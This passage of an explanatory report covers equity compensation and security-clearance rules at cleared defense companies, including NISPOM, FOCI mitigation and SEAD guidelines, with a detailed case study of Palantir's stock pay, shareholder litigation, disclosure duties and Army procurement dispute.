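# Equity Compensation at Cleared Defense Companies: Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX and the Precedent for Frontier AI Researchers

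## How startup equity and security clearances work

Equity compensation is pay in company stock or rights to it, alongside or in place of cash. Young American technology companies rely on it to hire engineers they could not afford on salary alone, and a few of these companies now do classified work for the United States government. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, SpaceX launches military satellites, and Anduril builds autonomous weapons. Each pays its staff partly in stock and has a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company may access classified information.

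An engineer at a cleared defense company can hold a Top Secret clearance, work on one of its classified programs, and become a millionaire from the company's stock. Under conflict-of-interest law, a civil servant who takes part in a decision about a contractor whose shares she owns may be committing a crime, but the contractor's own engineer commits no crime by working there while holding its stock. American security rules cover who owns and controls a company and who may see secrets, and they leave pay to the employer.

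Like employees of defense companies, researchers at the companies that train the most capable AI models hold valuable stock. The same rules would apply to them if they took on classified work.

### From grant to sale

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, called the strike price. If the share price rises above the strike price, the employee can buy at the strike price and keep the difference. If it falls below, she has no reason to use the option. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually time worked. She pays nothing for the share, so an RSU keeps some value even if the share price falls sharply. Startups tend to grant options early, when the strike price is low, and move to RSUs as they grow.

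Vesting is the schedule on which an employee earns the right to keep granted stock or options. Under a common four-year schedule with a one-year "cliff," nothing vests in the first twelve months, a quarter vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests monthly. Private companies often put a second condition on RSUs, such as a public listing or a sale of the company. They do this because shares count as wages when they are delivered, and an employee who could not sell them would owe income tax without sale proceeds to pay it.

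Tax law also shapes the strike price. Under section 409A of the Internal Revenue Code, an option priced below the share's fair market value on the grant date generally counts as deferred pay, and the employee owes income tax as it vests, plus an extra 20 percent tax. A listed company can use its market price as the fair value, while a private one hires an appraiser. The tax authorities presume the appraisal is reasonable for up to twelve months unless something important happens to the company. Appraisers usually value employees' common stock well below the price investors pay for preferred stock, partly because preferred holders get their money back first in a sale. Employees benefit from the lower value because it becomes their strike price.

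Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no open market and the company can usually block a private sale. Many of the larger startups therefore arrange a tender offer, in which the company or its investors buy shares from employees and other holders at a set price. Securities rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. The company normally decides who may sell and how much. If the company later lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up usually bars employees and other insiders from selling for a period after the listing, often 180 days.

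Suppose an engineer joins a startup whose investors have just paid $6 a share for preferred stock, while an appraiser values its common stock at $2. These figures are invented.

| When | What happens | Result for her, before tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day of the grant | She receives options on 48,000 shares at a strike price of $2 | Nothing yet |
| End of year 1 | 12,000 options vest, then 1,000 more each month | A right to buy, but nowhere to sell |
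| End of year 4 | The last of the 48,000 options vests | The same |
| Year 5 | A tender offer at $30 lets staff sell a quarter of their vested holdings. She pays $24,000 for 12,000 shares and sells them for $360,000 | $336,000 in cash, and a paper gain of $1,008,000 on the other 36,000 options |
| Year 7 | The company has listed and the lock-up has ended. She pays $72,000 for 36,000 shares and sells them at $40 | A further $1,368,000 |

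If she had resigned after eleven months, she would have left with no options. After thirty months she would have kept 30,000, though many companies give leavers only about 90 days to buy their shares. None of these steps depends on whether her work is secret. The money in year 5 comes from whoever buys the shares, not from the Pentagon. Whether her employer can charge any of the grant to a government contract is a separate accounting question.

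### How a company and its staff get cleared

The main security text is the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the online edition of Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers every company to which the executive branch gives classified information. An engineer can see classified information only if her employer has a facility clearance and she has a personnel clearance, which is the government's finding that an individual may have access to such information. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, and she may see only what her work requires.

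A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (section 117.9 of the rule) requires a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. Sponsorship can begin at the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified material, so a startup can be sponsored before it wins classified work, but it still needs an agency or cleared contractor that wants its product.

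One of five "cognizant security agencies" then decides whether to clear the company. The five are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the checking for defense work. The company has to exist under American law and be located in the United States or its territories. It needs a record of integrity in its dealings, enough cleared staff to run a security program, and a real government requirement for the access. It must not be under so much foreign influence that clearing it would be inconsistent with the national interest. The conditions listed in the eCFR text include nothing about salaries, bonuses or stock.

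Before a company can hold a clearance, some of its senior people, whom the rule calls key management personnel, must hold their own. They must include a senior management official with final authority over the facility, a facility security officer, and an official in charge of the insider threat program. One person may fill more than one of these posts. The eCFR's *Procedures*, section 117.7 of the rule, requires these officials to be U.S. citizens, barring exceptional circumstances, and to hold clearances at the same level as the company's.

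Other influential officers and directors also go on the list. The security agency can require them to hold a clearance or let the company's board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board affirms that the named person will not have classified information and does not hold a position from which to harm the company's classified work. A venture capitalist who sits on the board because her fund led an investment round can therefore stay uncleared if the agency accepts the board's description of her role.

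For ordinary staff, the citizenship rule is stricter than any company's pay rules. Contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may need classified access. A non-citizen with rare and urgently needed skills can get a "limited access authorization", which never extends to Top Secret or intelligence information. A startup with an international workforce therefore employs both cleared and uncleared engineers, often on the same vesting schedule.

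### Foreign owners

The part of the rule most relevant to stock covers foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide management matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a parallel regulation for all federal agencies, has nearly the same test. "Foreign interest" includes any person who is not a citizen or national of the United States, so a French engineer in California counts, as does a sovereign wealth fund.

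Companies disclose their foreign ties on Standard Form 328. The Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) has nine yes-or-no questions, four of which carry or contain a numerical threshold or sit close to the ownership of shares:

- Do foreign persons own, directly or indirectly, 5 percent or more of any class of the company's stock?
- Does the company own 10 percent or more of any foreign interest?
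- Did it draw 5 percent or more of last year's revenue or net income from a single foreign person, or 15 percent or more from foreign persons together?
- Does any foreign person have the power to control the choice of directors or managers, whether or not that person has used it?

The remaining questions cover foreign directors and managers, foreign contracts, foreign debt, managers' outside positions abroad, and anything else that might give a foreigner influence. These figures come from the May 2025 edition. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a revision dated February 2026.

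The 5 percent line triggers paperwork and does not limit foreign investment. A company that answers "yes" must hand over shareholder agreements and a table of its owners. The security agency then assesses the risk, considering the size of the stake, the country's espionage record, any foreign government ownership and the sensitivity of the information the company would handle. A passive 6 percent holder from a friendly country may not matter much, while a 3 percent holder with a contractual veto over the choice of chief executive could matter a great deal. The company would have to disclose that veto when answering the question about control.

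The threshold applies to each class of stock separately. Startups commonly have several classes, one for each investment round plus common stock for founders and staff. A foreign fund with 2 percent of the whole company can therefore easily own a quarter of one round. If several foreign persons from one country together hold 5 percent, the company also has to identify each of them on the form.

When employees sell shares in a tender offer that brings in a new foreign investor, or lifts an existing one over a threshold, the company must report a material change on an updated form. The eCFR text separately requires contractors to report any change of ownership, "including stock transfers that affect control of the entity." The sale of the engineer's 12,000 shares would not affect control of the company, but a buyer who acquired the shares of several thousand colleagues might. Even then, the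 company would have to report the change, not the employees who sold.

The form's glossary defines "stock option", but none of the nine questions uses the term. The ownership question counts outstanding shares, which don't include unexercised options. The glossary defines a "beneficial owner" as someone who can vote a security or direct its disposal, and an option carries no vote. An employee's options therefore seem to count toward ownership only once she exercises them.

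When foreign ownership poses a risk, the NISPOM rule provides a series of remedies, each of which restricts the foreign owner more than the last.

| Measure | Position of the foreign owner | What the owner loses | What the owner keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board resolution | Minority holder who cannot fill a board seat | Any access to classified information, which the board certifies every year | Shares and votes |
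| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Access, and an unsupervised board: at least one cleared U.S. citizen joins as an outside director | Shares, votes and the board seat |
| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | Access, and any majority on the board | A minority of seats and a direct voice in the business |
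| Proxy agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | Its votes, which pass to cleared U.S. citizens whom the government approves | Legal title and the financial benefit |
| Voting trust | Effectively owns or controls the company | Its votes and legal title to its shares | The financial benefit, as beneficiary of the trust |

The lightest form of FOCI mitigation, a board resolution, is mostly paperwork. The Defense Security Service (DSS), DCSA's predecessor, gave the example of a British national who held 10 percent of the voting stock but had no right to appoint a director. DSS would have used a board resolution in his case. The Department of Energy's *FOCI Mitigation Agreement Definitions* describe the resolution as a binding document in which the board acknowledges the foreign investors and denies them access to classified or controlled information. It also names the shareholder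 and records the number and type of shares.

Security control agreements and stricter arrangements affect the company's daily work. The board must set up a permanent government security committee of the outside directors, trustees or proxy holders and the cleared company officers who sit on the board. A technology control plan sets what non-citizen employees and visitors may see, using measures such as badges and separate work areas. An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from the foreign owner's. DCSA, or whichever body oversees the case, meets with the committee at least once a year.

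A special security agreement lets a foreign owner keep a voice in the company, but it restricts the company's access to "proscribed information" (Top Secret material, intelligence sources, special access programs, cryptographic systems and nuclear weapons data). The company generally needs a finding that access would serve the national interest, although the law exempts some companies. A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't need this finding, because the foreign owner no longer votes its shares. The proxy holders or trustees run the company independently, though the agreement may let the owner approve or refuse a few large steps, such as a merger, a sale of most of the assets or a bankruptcy filing.

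None of these measures removes the owner's financial interest. Even under a voting trust, a foreign owner remains the beneficiary and gets richer if the company doubles in value because of its classified work. This is the best evidence in the regulation that its drafters considered a financial interest tolerable, even in foreign hands, once the owner could no longer use it to direct the company or obtain classified information. A stricter rule would be odd for an American engineer who has a clearance and owns 0.001 percent of the company.

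### Companies without classified contracts

These rules once applied only to classified work, so a company that sold the Pentagon sensitive but unclassified technology had no general duty to disclose its ownership to DCSA. Congress set out to change that in section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, and on May 7, 2026, the Department of Defense published a proposed rule to implement it. Venable (2026), a law firm, quotes the department as reasoning that foreign adversaries had used ownership and influence to gain access to sensitive unclassified information, intellectual property and critical technologies.

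Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2026), a company bidding for a contract worth more than $5 million would file Standard Form 328 and contact details for its beneficial owners in a government database, and DCSA would review the filing. The contracting officer could not award, modify or extend the contract unless the database listed the company as eligible. If DCSA found a foreign influence risk that could be reduced, the company would have to agree at the time of award to put the remedy in place within 90 days. The company would also have to keep its information current for the life of the contract. Covered subcontractors would have the same duties.

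Purchases of commercial products and services would be exempt by default, which could cover a startup that sells the military an ordinary software subscription. The exemption would not apply if a designated senior official found a national security risk in the data, systems or processes involved. The department had not yet designated that official, so the exemption's scope was still unknown.

The department roughly estimates that the rule will affect 37,740 entities, 57 percent of them small businesses. It started with the average of 3,774 separate entities a year that won relevant contracts above $5 million in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, then assumed an average of two bidders per award and five subcontractors for each winning company. Pillsbury, another law firm, puts the number of companies under FOCI oversight at about 2,000 before the rule and more than 40,000 after it. DCSA aims to finish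 each pre-award review in 25 business days. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, supports the rule's aim but warns of delayed purchases and new barriers for subcontractors.

Comments on the proposed FOCI rule closed on July 6, 2026. In *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), Covington expected a final version before the end of the year. Butzel's *Analyzing DoD's Proposal to Require Extensive FOCI Disclosures and Mitigation Measures* (2026) still described it as a proposal on July 21. Under the rule, a startup would need an orderly record of its shareholders, including foreign funds, years before it sought a facility clearance. That record would include employees' stock, but the proposal, like the NISPOM rule, is about who owns the stock.

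### Money and foreign ties in a personal clearance

Government adjudicators decide on the engineer's own clearance using Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the criteria that the Director of National Intelligence issued for the whole executive branch. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes the method as the "whole-person concept," in which officials weigh all the reliable information about someone's past and present, favorable and unfavorable, before deciding whether that person is an acceptable risk. No single fact automatically decides the outcome, and the directive sets no limit on wealth.

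Two of the thirteen guidelines in *SEAD 4* (2017) bear on stock. The one on financial considerations is mostly about people with too little money, and lists overspending, heavy debt, unpaid taxes and gambling. But it also lists "unexplained affluence", meaning a lifestyle, a rise in net worth or money transfers "inconsistent with known legal sources of income." The U.S. Army's *Financial Considerations*, apparently an older version of the guideline, explains that unexplained wealth often comes from profitable crime. Adjudicators remember espionage cases such as that of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow and paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary.

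A stock windfall is easy to explain. The engineer in the example has a grant agreement, a vesting record, the tender offer documents and a tax form from her employer, and every figure in them matches the deposit in her bank account. The condition in the directive therefore does not apply to her. If an adjudicator raised the matter anyway, the directive lists affluence from a legal source of income as a mitigating condition.

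The guideline on foreign influence covers relatives, friends and property abroad. A substantial financial interest in a foreign country, or in a foreign-owned business, can count against an applicant if it exposes her to pressure. This condition is old. What looks like the earlier text, *Foreign Influence*, reproduced on a forum for clearance holders, already lists "a substantial business, financial, or property interest in a foreign country". Stock in an American employer does not fit that description, but stock in the foreign parent of an American subsidiary could. An engineer whose RSUs deliver shares of a European arms group has a foreign financial interest through her pay. The adjudicator would then ask how large it was and whether anyone could use it against her. Shares she had received routinely and could sell on an open market would give others little leverage over her.

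People with clearances have a reporting duty separate from adjudication. The Security Executive Agent's *SEAD 3* lists what they must disclose between investigations, and the NISPOM rule applies it to contractor staff. Everyone with a clearance must report foreign travel and close or continuing ties with foreign nationals. Holders of Top Secret clearances must report more, including foreign bank accounts, foreign property and direct involvement in a foreign business. They must also report financial anomalies, which cover bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and any unusual infusion of assets of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance, winnings or "similar financial gain".

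A salary is plainly not an unusual infusion, and RSUs that arrive every quarter and are taxed as wages look much like salary. A single tender offer payment of $336,000, five years after the grant, is harder to classify, and the examples in the directive do not settle whether it counts. The cautious course is to report it, which takes a short statement of the amount and the source. Failing to report it is riskier than the payment itself, because an automated records check may turn up the deposit and the employee would then have to explain the omission.

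Some posts involve fuller disclosure. Under the eCFR text, a contracting agency can require contractor employees to complete a financial disclosure form, and the company must give them the opportunity to do so in line with privacy law. The form shows the agency what employees hold but does not oblige them to sell it.

Equity is more likely to threaten a clearance through debt than through wealth. The engineer might, for example, exercise her other 36,000 options in year 5 because she expects a listing, and hold the shares. They would cost her $72,000 and have a market value of $1,080,000. Depending on the type of option, she would owe either ordinary income tax or the alternative minimum tax on a gain of about a million dollars, and the bill could well exceed $200,000. If the listing then failed and the share price collapsed, she would have a large tax debt on money she never received, and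 possibly a loan as well. One of the clearance guidelines lists both unpaid taxes and excessive debt as concerns. Many employees of technology companies ended up with this kind of tax debt after the crash of 2000. Adjudicators can consider bad luck and a repayment plan, but she would have to show evidence of both.

### Whether any rule forbids equity pay

Sections 117.7 to 117.11 of the NISPOM rule govern who gets a clearance, who keeps it and what they must report. They do not limit how a contractor pays its people. Most of the later sections deal with training, marking and storing documents, visits, subcontractors and computer systems. Directive 4 does not list stock in one's own American employer as a concern. The expected answer holds up, but the texts do mention stock, and a few passages come closer to the engineer's position than the general principle suggests.

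The definition of key management personnel includes officials who "hold majority interest or stock in the entity", along with those who have authority over its management. Read broadly, "or stock" would cover every official who owns a single share. The more natural reading is that "majority" applies to both "interest" and "stock", and the rule leaves the final list to the security agency in any case. On either reading, people on the list need only a clearance or a formal exclusion. They don't have to give up their shares, and an engineer who already holds a clearance would meet the stricter requirement.

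Grants to foreign staff create a little more paperwork. If a company's Canadian employees together owned 5 percent of its common stock, the company would have to identify them on Standard Form 328, because holders from one country are counted together. The form also covers agreements of any kind with foreign persons, and its instructions mention visa sponsorship, so a stock award agreement with a non-citizen seems to be covered too. Scattered small shareholders with no power to choose directors would be an easy case for DCSA. If it wanted any remedy, that would most likely be a board resolution, and the employees would keep their grants.

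The eCFR text seems to exclude shareholders from only one group, the citizens who guard a company against its foreign owner. Anyone newly appointed as a trustee, proxy holder or outside director must be "completely disinterested", with no past ties to the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. An engineer with vested options could not plausibly meet that test, nor could a retired executive who had kept his shares. The drafters treated a personal stake as a problem for the few people whose job is to be independent of the company's owners, but they set no such condition for the people who do the classified work.

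## Palantir: stock pay at a software company with classified customers

Palantir started in 2003 by building software for American intelligence analysts. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit fund that the CIA set up to invest in startups, was an early investor. Palantir competed with Google and Facebook for engineers, offering them lower salaries and more stock options. Its shares had no public market for the first 17 years, so employees worried about how to sell them, as employees at other startups do.

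### Salary or options

William Alden's October 2016 article *Ex-Palantir Employees Are Struggling To Sell Their Shares* described a 2015 Palantir offer-letter template. New hires could choose among three pay packages, with more stock options for those who took a lower salary. Palantir told them it hoped the options would "ultimately constitute the bulk of your overall compensation." It also invited them to imagine the company being worth $50 billion, $100 billion or $200 billion, when investors valued it at $20 billion at the time.

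Even the "high" salary was modest, because Palantir capped cash pay far below what top engineers could earn elsewhere in Silicon Valley. Alden's *Palantir To Buy Up To $225 Million Of Stock From Employees* reported that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder who had become a venture capitalist, publicly confirmed the cap. In April 2016 Alex Karp, the chief executive, gave a 20 percent raise to everyone with at least 18 months' service. More than 100 people, 5.8 percent of the staff, had left since January.

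Lonsdale thought turnover had only risen to the Silicon Valley norm, according to Fortune (2016), but he listed employees' vesting stock among the reasons for the raise. Unvested options are a good reason to stay, but by 2016 many longer-serving Palantir employees held options that had already vested.

### Selling without a market

Palantir let staff sell some stock back to the company in what it called liquidity events. In April 2015 it paid $6.13 a share and spent $50 million. Each person could sell up to 10 percent of their equity or $425,000 worth, whichever was less. In 2016 it offered $7.40 a share and up to $225 million in total, with limits of 12.5 percent or $500,000. The 2016 price was generous, since three mutual funds valued their preferred shares, which are normally worth more than common stock, at $5.92 each.

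BuzzFeed News' *Palantir Seeks To Muzzle Former Employees* describes the contract that former employees had to sign to take the offer. They renewed their nondisclosure agreements, promised not to recruit Palantir staff for 12 months, and gave up any legal claims against the company and its executives. If a reporter contacted them, they had to tell Palantir immediately and send it a copy of the inquiry within three business days. They also had to keep the agreement secret. These private terms were separate from the government nondisclosure agreement that every cleared person signs. Palantir could impose them because it was the best buyer available.

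Former employees could try outside brokers instead, but Palantir warned that this might exclude them from later company purchases. By autumn 2016, the outside market had almost stopped. In a private Facebook group, former staff discussed brokers who no longer replied, and one of them tried to arrange a block sale in China. Some had three years to exercise their options or lose them. Exercising meant paying the strike price and the tax on shares they could not resell. One took out a personal loan to do it. Another had a year to pay off "a hefty debt" and was counting on the proceeds of a sale to do it. Clearance adjudicators would examine a loan like that if a cleared engineer had one.

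Karp had long opposed going public, but in October 2016, four years before Palantir listed, he told a conference that the company was preparing for a possible listing and that its workers "need to know that they have liquidity at a fair price" (Fortune, 2016).

Meanwhile, the options lost much of their appeal. Fortune's *Palantir Is Said to Cut Stock Price as Writedowns Sap Morale* (2019) carried a Bloomberg report that Palantir had cut the strike price of staff options to about $6, in some cases more than $1 below the original. Companies rarely do this, and when they do, it is usually after a funding round at a lower valuation, which Palantir had not had. Its shares were trading privately at an average of about $4.75, so even the repriced options cost more to exercise than the shares would sell for. Palantir presumably could not cut the price much further because options priced below the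 shares' appraised value incur a tax penalty.

| Date | Price per share | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $11.38 | Funding round that valued Palantir at $20 billion |
| April 2015 | $6.13 | Company purchase from staff |
| Mid-2016 | $7.40 | Company purchase from current and former staff |
| Early 2019 | About $6 | Reduced strike price of staff options |
| Early 2019 | About $4.75 | Average private resale price, according to a broker |
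| January to August 2020 | $5.35 | Average private sale, weighted by volume |
| End of 2025 | About $178 | Market price implied by the company's option figures |

The 2020 average comes from Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020). Someone who sold at $7.40 in 2016 did better than most people who sold over the next four years, but received about a twenty-fourth of the share's value at the end of 2025. Nobody deciding in 2016 whether to borrow money to exercise their options could have known that, and they had little information to use because a private company does not have to publish accounts.

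### The KT4 dispute

Even large shareholders struggled to get information. KT4 Partners, the investment vehicle of Marc Abramowitz, first put $100,000 into Palantir around 2003 and eventually held a stake worth an estimated $60 million. Its contracts gave it the right to inspect the company's books and a right of first offer, which let it buy stock when Palantir issued new shares. A separate agreement let Palantir, and then certain investors, buy any block of shares a covered investor wanted to sell.

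In *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) recounts how the relationship ended. In 2015 Karp accused Abramowitz of stealing the company's intellectual property. Abramowitz tried to sell KT4's stake to a private equity fund, but the sale fell through. He testified that Palantir had deliberately blocked the sale, an allegation that was the subject of a separate lawsuit. In August 2016 KT4 used its contractual right to ask for information, and Palantir replied that it was reviewing the request.

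On September 1 Palantir amended the investors' agreement and sued KT4 in California. The amendments raised the number of shares an investor needed for inspection rights from five million to ten million. KT4 had about 5.7 million. The amendments also let Palantir refuse requests it considered improper, if enough large investors agreed, and withhold anything it reasonably regarded as a trade secret.

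KT4 went to court in Delaware, where shareholders have a statutory right to inspect records for a proper purpose. The trial court held that KT4 had a proper purpose in investigating Palantir's repeated failure to hold annual shareholder meetings, the amendments, and possible breaches of investors' rights to take part in stock sales. In January 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the trial court's order but reversed it on two points, both in KT4's favor. It let KT4 have emails as well, because Palantir had done formal business by email and conceded that no board minutes or resolutions on the amendments existed. It also loosened a restriction that largely confined KT4 to a single Delaware court if it sued over what it found.

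The court ruled only on access to records, not on whether Palantir had cheated anyone. An investor with $60 million at stake and a written contract needed more than two years of requests and litigation to establish which records it could see. An engineer with 20,000 options had much less leverage and could expect to see little, even though her stock was a larger part of her wealth.

### The listing and the figures since

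Palantir went public on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2020 through a direct listing, in which existing holders, including employees, sell their own shares to the public. The company raises no money this way, unlike in an ordinary public offering, where it sells new shares through banks. Palantir imposed a lock-up that barred holders from selling much of the stock until after it had published its 2020 results.

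In August 2020, just before the listing, the board granted a few officers 3.9 million RSUs and options on 162 million shares, according to Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Karp received options on 141 million of those shares. ExecPay News' *Palantir Technologies CEO Alexander Karp's 2020 pay jumps 8,979% to $1.1B* (2021) attributes $798 million of his $1.1 billion in reported pay for 2020 to options and $1.1 million to salary. Fortune (2025) reported that he had received no grants since.

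The board set a high strike price on at least part of that grant. About 80 million options of all kinds were still unvested at the end of 2025. Their average strike price, calculated from totals in the 10-K, was $11.38, the price investors paid in 2015. In the summer of 2020 the shares were selling privately for about half that, so an officer holding an option at that price would gain nothing unless the shares roughly doubled. They rose far more than that, and while Karp's reported pay for 2024 was $4.63 million, it was $6.8 billion on a newer measure that counts changes in the value of earlier awards.

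Total stock-based compensation is a better guide to ordinary employees' stock pay. It is the accounting value of awards on the day of the grant, spread over the period in which employees earn them. In this table, the figures for the last three years come from the 10-K. Those for 2021 and 2022 come from financial-data sites, whose figures for the later years match the filing.

| Year | Stock-based compensation | Revenue | Share of revenue |
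| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $778 million | $1.5 billion | 50% |
| 2022 | $565 million | $1.9 billion | 30% |
| 2023 | $476 million | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $692 million | $2.9 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $684 million | $4.5 billion | 15% |

Stock pay has fallen as a share of revenue because revenue tripled while the dollar amount stayed in roughly the same range. Stock pay per employee is still high. It averaged about $100,000 in 2019, according to eFinancialCareers (2020), and $684 million divided among the 4,429 full-time employees at the end of 2025 comes to about $154,000. That average includes the officers' awards, so a typical engineer's figure would be lower.

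Employees gained much more from stock pay than Palantir recorded as an expense. People who exercised options in 2025 made $3.0 billion, the difference between the strike price and the market price on the day. The 26 million RSUs that vested that year were worth $504 million when Palantir granted them and would have been worth about $4.6 billion at the year-end price. That difference came from the stock market and, through dilution, from other shareholders, not from customers. The number of shares grew by about 2 percent during the year. Palantir did have one sizable cash cost, $156 million in employer payroll taxes on stock pay.

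Palantir has also changed the kinds of equity it grants, and it issued no options from 2023 to 2025. New employees typically get RSUs that vest over four years. Some staff also receive performance RSUs, which depend on company goals and generally vest within three months. Palantir's most unusual award is a stock appreciation right, which pays the holder the rise in the share price above a set level, up to a cap. The rights vest over as long as nine years, and holders can exercise them only in a short window at the end, if the share price has reached a threshold. Employees therefore have to stay a long time to collect the money, and the cap makes the award cheaper for the company.

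Salaries have risen as well. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Palantir Pays Its Top Tech Talent* found base pay of $210,000 to $250,000 for AI and machine-learning researchers in the company's visa filings. Those filings cover workers on H-1B visas, who mostly cannot hold clearances because they are not citizens, so the figures reflect pay for uncleared staff.

### What Palantir tells investors about clearances and staff

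In the risk disclosures required of listed companies, Palantir treats both clearances and stock as problems of keeping the right people. It warns that it may not get clearances for employees in time, and that people who already have them are hard to recruit and may leave. Customers could then end classified contracts. If Palantir lost its facility clearance, it might be unable to bid for new classified work and could lose existing contracts that depend on that clearance.

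Palantir warns that if its share price falls or stays flat, recruits may prefer a competitor's offer. It also warns that if the price rises a lot, employees with vested awards may feel free to leave, and the proceeds of share sales "may reduce their motivation to continue to work for us." Its warning about clearances does not mention stock, but a cleared engineer who becomes rich and resigns is harder to replace than an uncleared one, because her successor may have to wait many months for a clearance. A high share price can therefore slow classified work.

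### Reporting on contracts it cannot describe

Palantir is not allowed to discuss its classified work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots* (2020) noted that for some years the company preferred to talk about its corporate customers anyway. As a listed company, it now has to tell investors about its business while keeping some of it secret. Two provisions of American securities law deal with this.

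The broader rule, the SEC's Rule 0-6, prohibits a company from putting classified information in a registration statement, annual report or other filing, even if the usual disclosure rules would require it. A company that omits material for this reason is supposed to file a statement from the responsible agency that the material is classified or awaiting a classification decision, so it cannot withhold something just by declaring it too sensitive to publish.

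Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act is much narrower. Listed companies must keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. The section removes liability under those two duties for someone who cooperates with an agency on a national security matter, but only if the head of the agency, acting under presidential authority, has issued a specific written directive. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it. Each year the agency sends a summary of its directives to the intelligence committees of Congress, but shareholders never see it. The general ban on securities fraud still applies, so the section does not permit lying to investors.

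A company with classified contracts can therefore stay silent about a program, but it cannot make a false statement to hide it. In practice it reports totals. Palantir discloses that government customers as a group provided 54 percent of its revenue in 2025 and that its government contracts have $4.4 billion in remaining value, but it does not say which contracts are classified.

An investor can reasonably object that she is buying Palantir stock without full information. Palantir acknowledges in its 10-K that investors have less insight into its classified programs and less ability to evaluate their risks. She cannot tell whether a secret program is late, whether the agency is unhappy with it, or whether it would embarrass the company if made public.

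The usual reply is that revenue from secret contracts is still counted in the reported total, which is checked by outside auditors who can use cleared staff where necessary. Palantir also says the risks of its classified work have not historically differed much from those of its other government contracts. The problem is also limited by the size of its customers. The three largest together supplied 16 percent of revenue in 2025, so any single customer, secret or not, supplied less than that.

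An audit can establish that an agency paid, but it gives little idea of whether the agency will renew, and many of Palantir's contracts let the customer cancel at any time. Palantir also counts each agency or division with its own contract as a separate customer, so several classified programs in different agencies could add up to a large share of the business without any of them standing out in the customer figures. Investors have good evidence about past revenue but have to take management's word for much of the rest. Employees paid in stock are investors too, and a clearance gives them only limited help, since an engineer may see only the programs she works on.

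### Selling shares while knowing secrets

However, an employee with a clearance can learn things she must not trade on. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, an employee who knows something important and unpublished about her company has to disclose it or refrain from trading. If the information is classified, disclosing it would be a serious crime, so she has to refrain from trading.

Whether an employee can trade depends largely on whether the information she holds is "material," meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it significant. At a company with $4.5 billion in revenue, a secret $4 million order would rarely be material, but news that an agency was about to cancel a secret program worth $300 million a year very probably would be. Between those amounts the employee needs advice, but the company's lawyer may not be cleared for the program. She could tell the lawyer that she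 should not trade and withhold the reason, or the company could appoint a cleared lawyer to handle such questions.

Ordinary trading windows only partly prevent employees from trading on inside information. Many companies let staff trade for a few weeks after quarterly results, on the theory that investors then know what the staff know. But a classified contract may never be announced. Investors see its effect gradually, as its revenue enters the company's totals, and until then someone on the program may know more than the market even during an open window.

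A pre-set trading plan is the usual solution. Under Rule 10b5-1, an employee can trade while she has inside information if she arranged the trades when she had none. She must act in good faith and give up control over the timing. Since 2023, most employees have had to wait at least 30 days after adopting a plan before the first sale, and officers and directors at least 90 days.

Suppose an engineer adopts a plan in March to sell 500 shares on the first trading day of every month from May. In August she learns that a secret program will double in size. Her September sale can go ahead, because she decided on it in March. If she had instead learned the news in February, she could not have adopted the plan until the information was public or no longer mattered. Someone who is always learning about large secret programs may struggle to find a time when she can adopt a plan, so the best time is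 probably before she joins such a program. An employee who cannot sell for a long period still owns her stock, but its value can fall while she waits.

Neither rule forbids a cleared employee from owning her company's shares, but both limit when she can sell them. The same limits apply to an uncleared colleague who knows about an unannounced merger. That colleague can expect the merger to become public, whereas the classified information may stay secret.

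### The Army lawsuit

Palantir's freedom to pay in stock also depends on how it sells to the government, which a dispute with the Army largely settled. The Army's main intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System, combined data from many sources, but its design was more than ten years old. In 2014 the Army began planning a second version and intended to hire one contractor to develop the new data architecture. Palantir argued that the Army could instead buy most of what it needed, because Palantir's Gotham software was already on sale and the Marine Corps was using it.

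A 1994 law, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, favored Palantir. It requires agencies to buy commercial products as far as practicable. Before asking for bids, an agency must research the market and use the results to determine whether a commercial product would meet its needs as is, with modifications, or after a reasonable change to the agency's requirements. A product can still count as commercial if the seller makes minor modifications for the government.

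According to the opinion in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), published on Justia, MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, recommended in 2014 that the Army combine a commercial platform with other software. An Army analysis in July 2015 also favored a mix of commercial and custom software. An Army market research report that same month concluded instead, with almost no explanation, that the system "cannot be procured as a commercial product." In December the Army asked for bids on a development contract. Palantir had proposed a fixed price, but the first order would be cost-type, with the government reimbursing the contractor's allowable costs and adding a fee.

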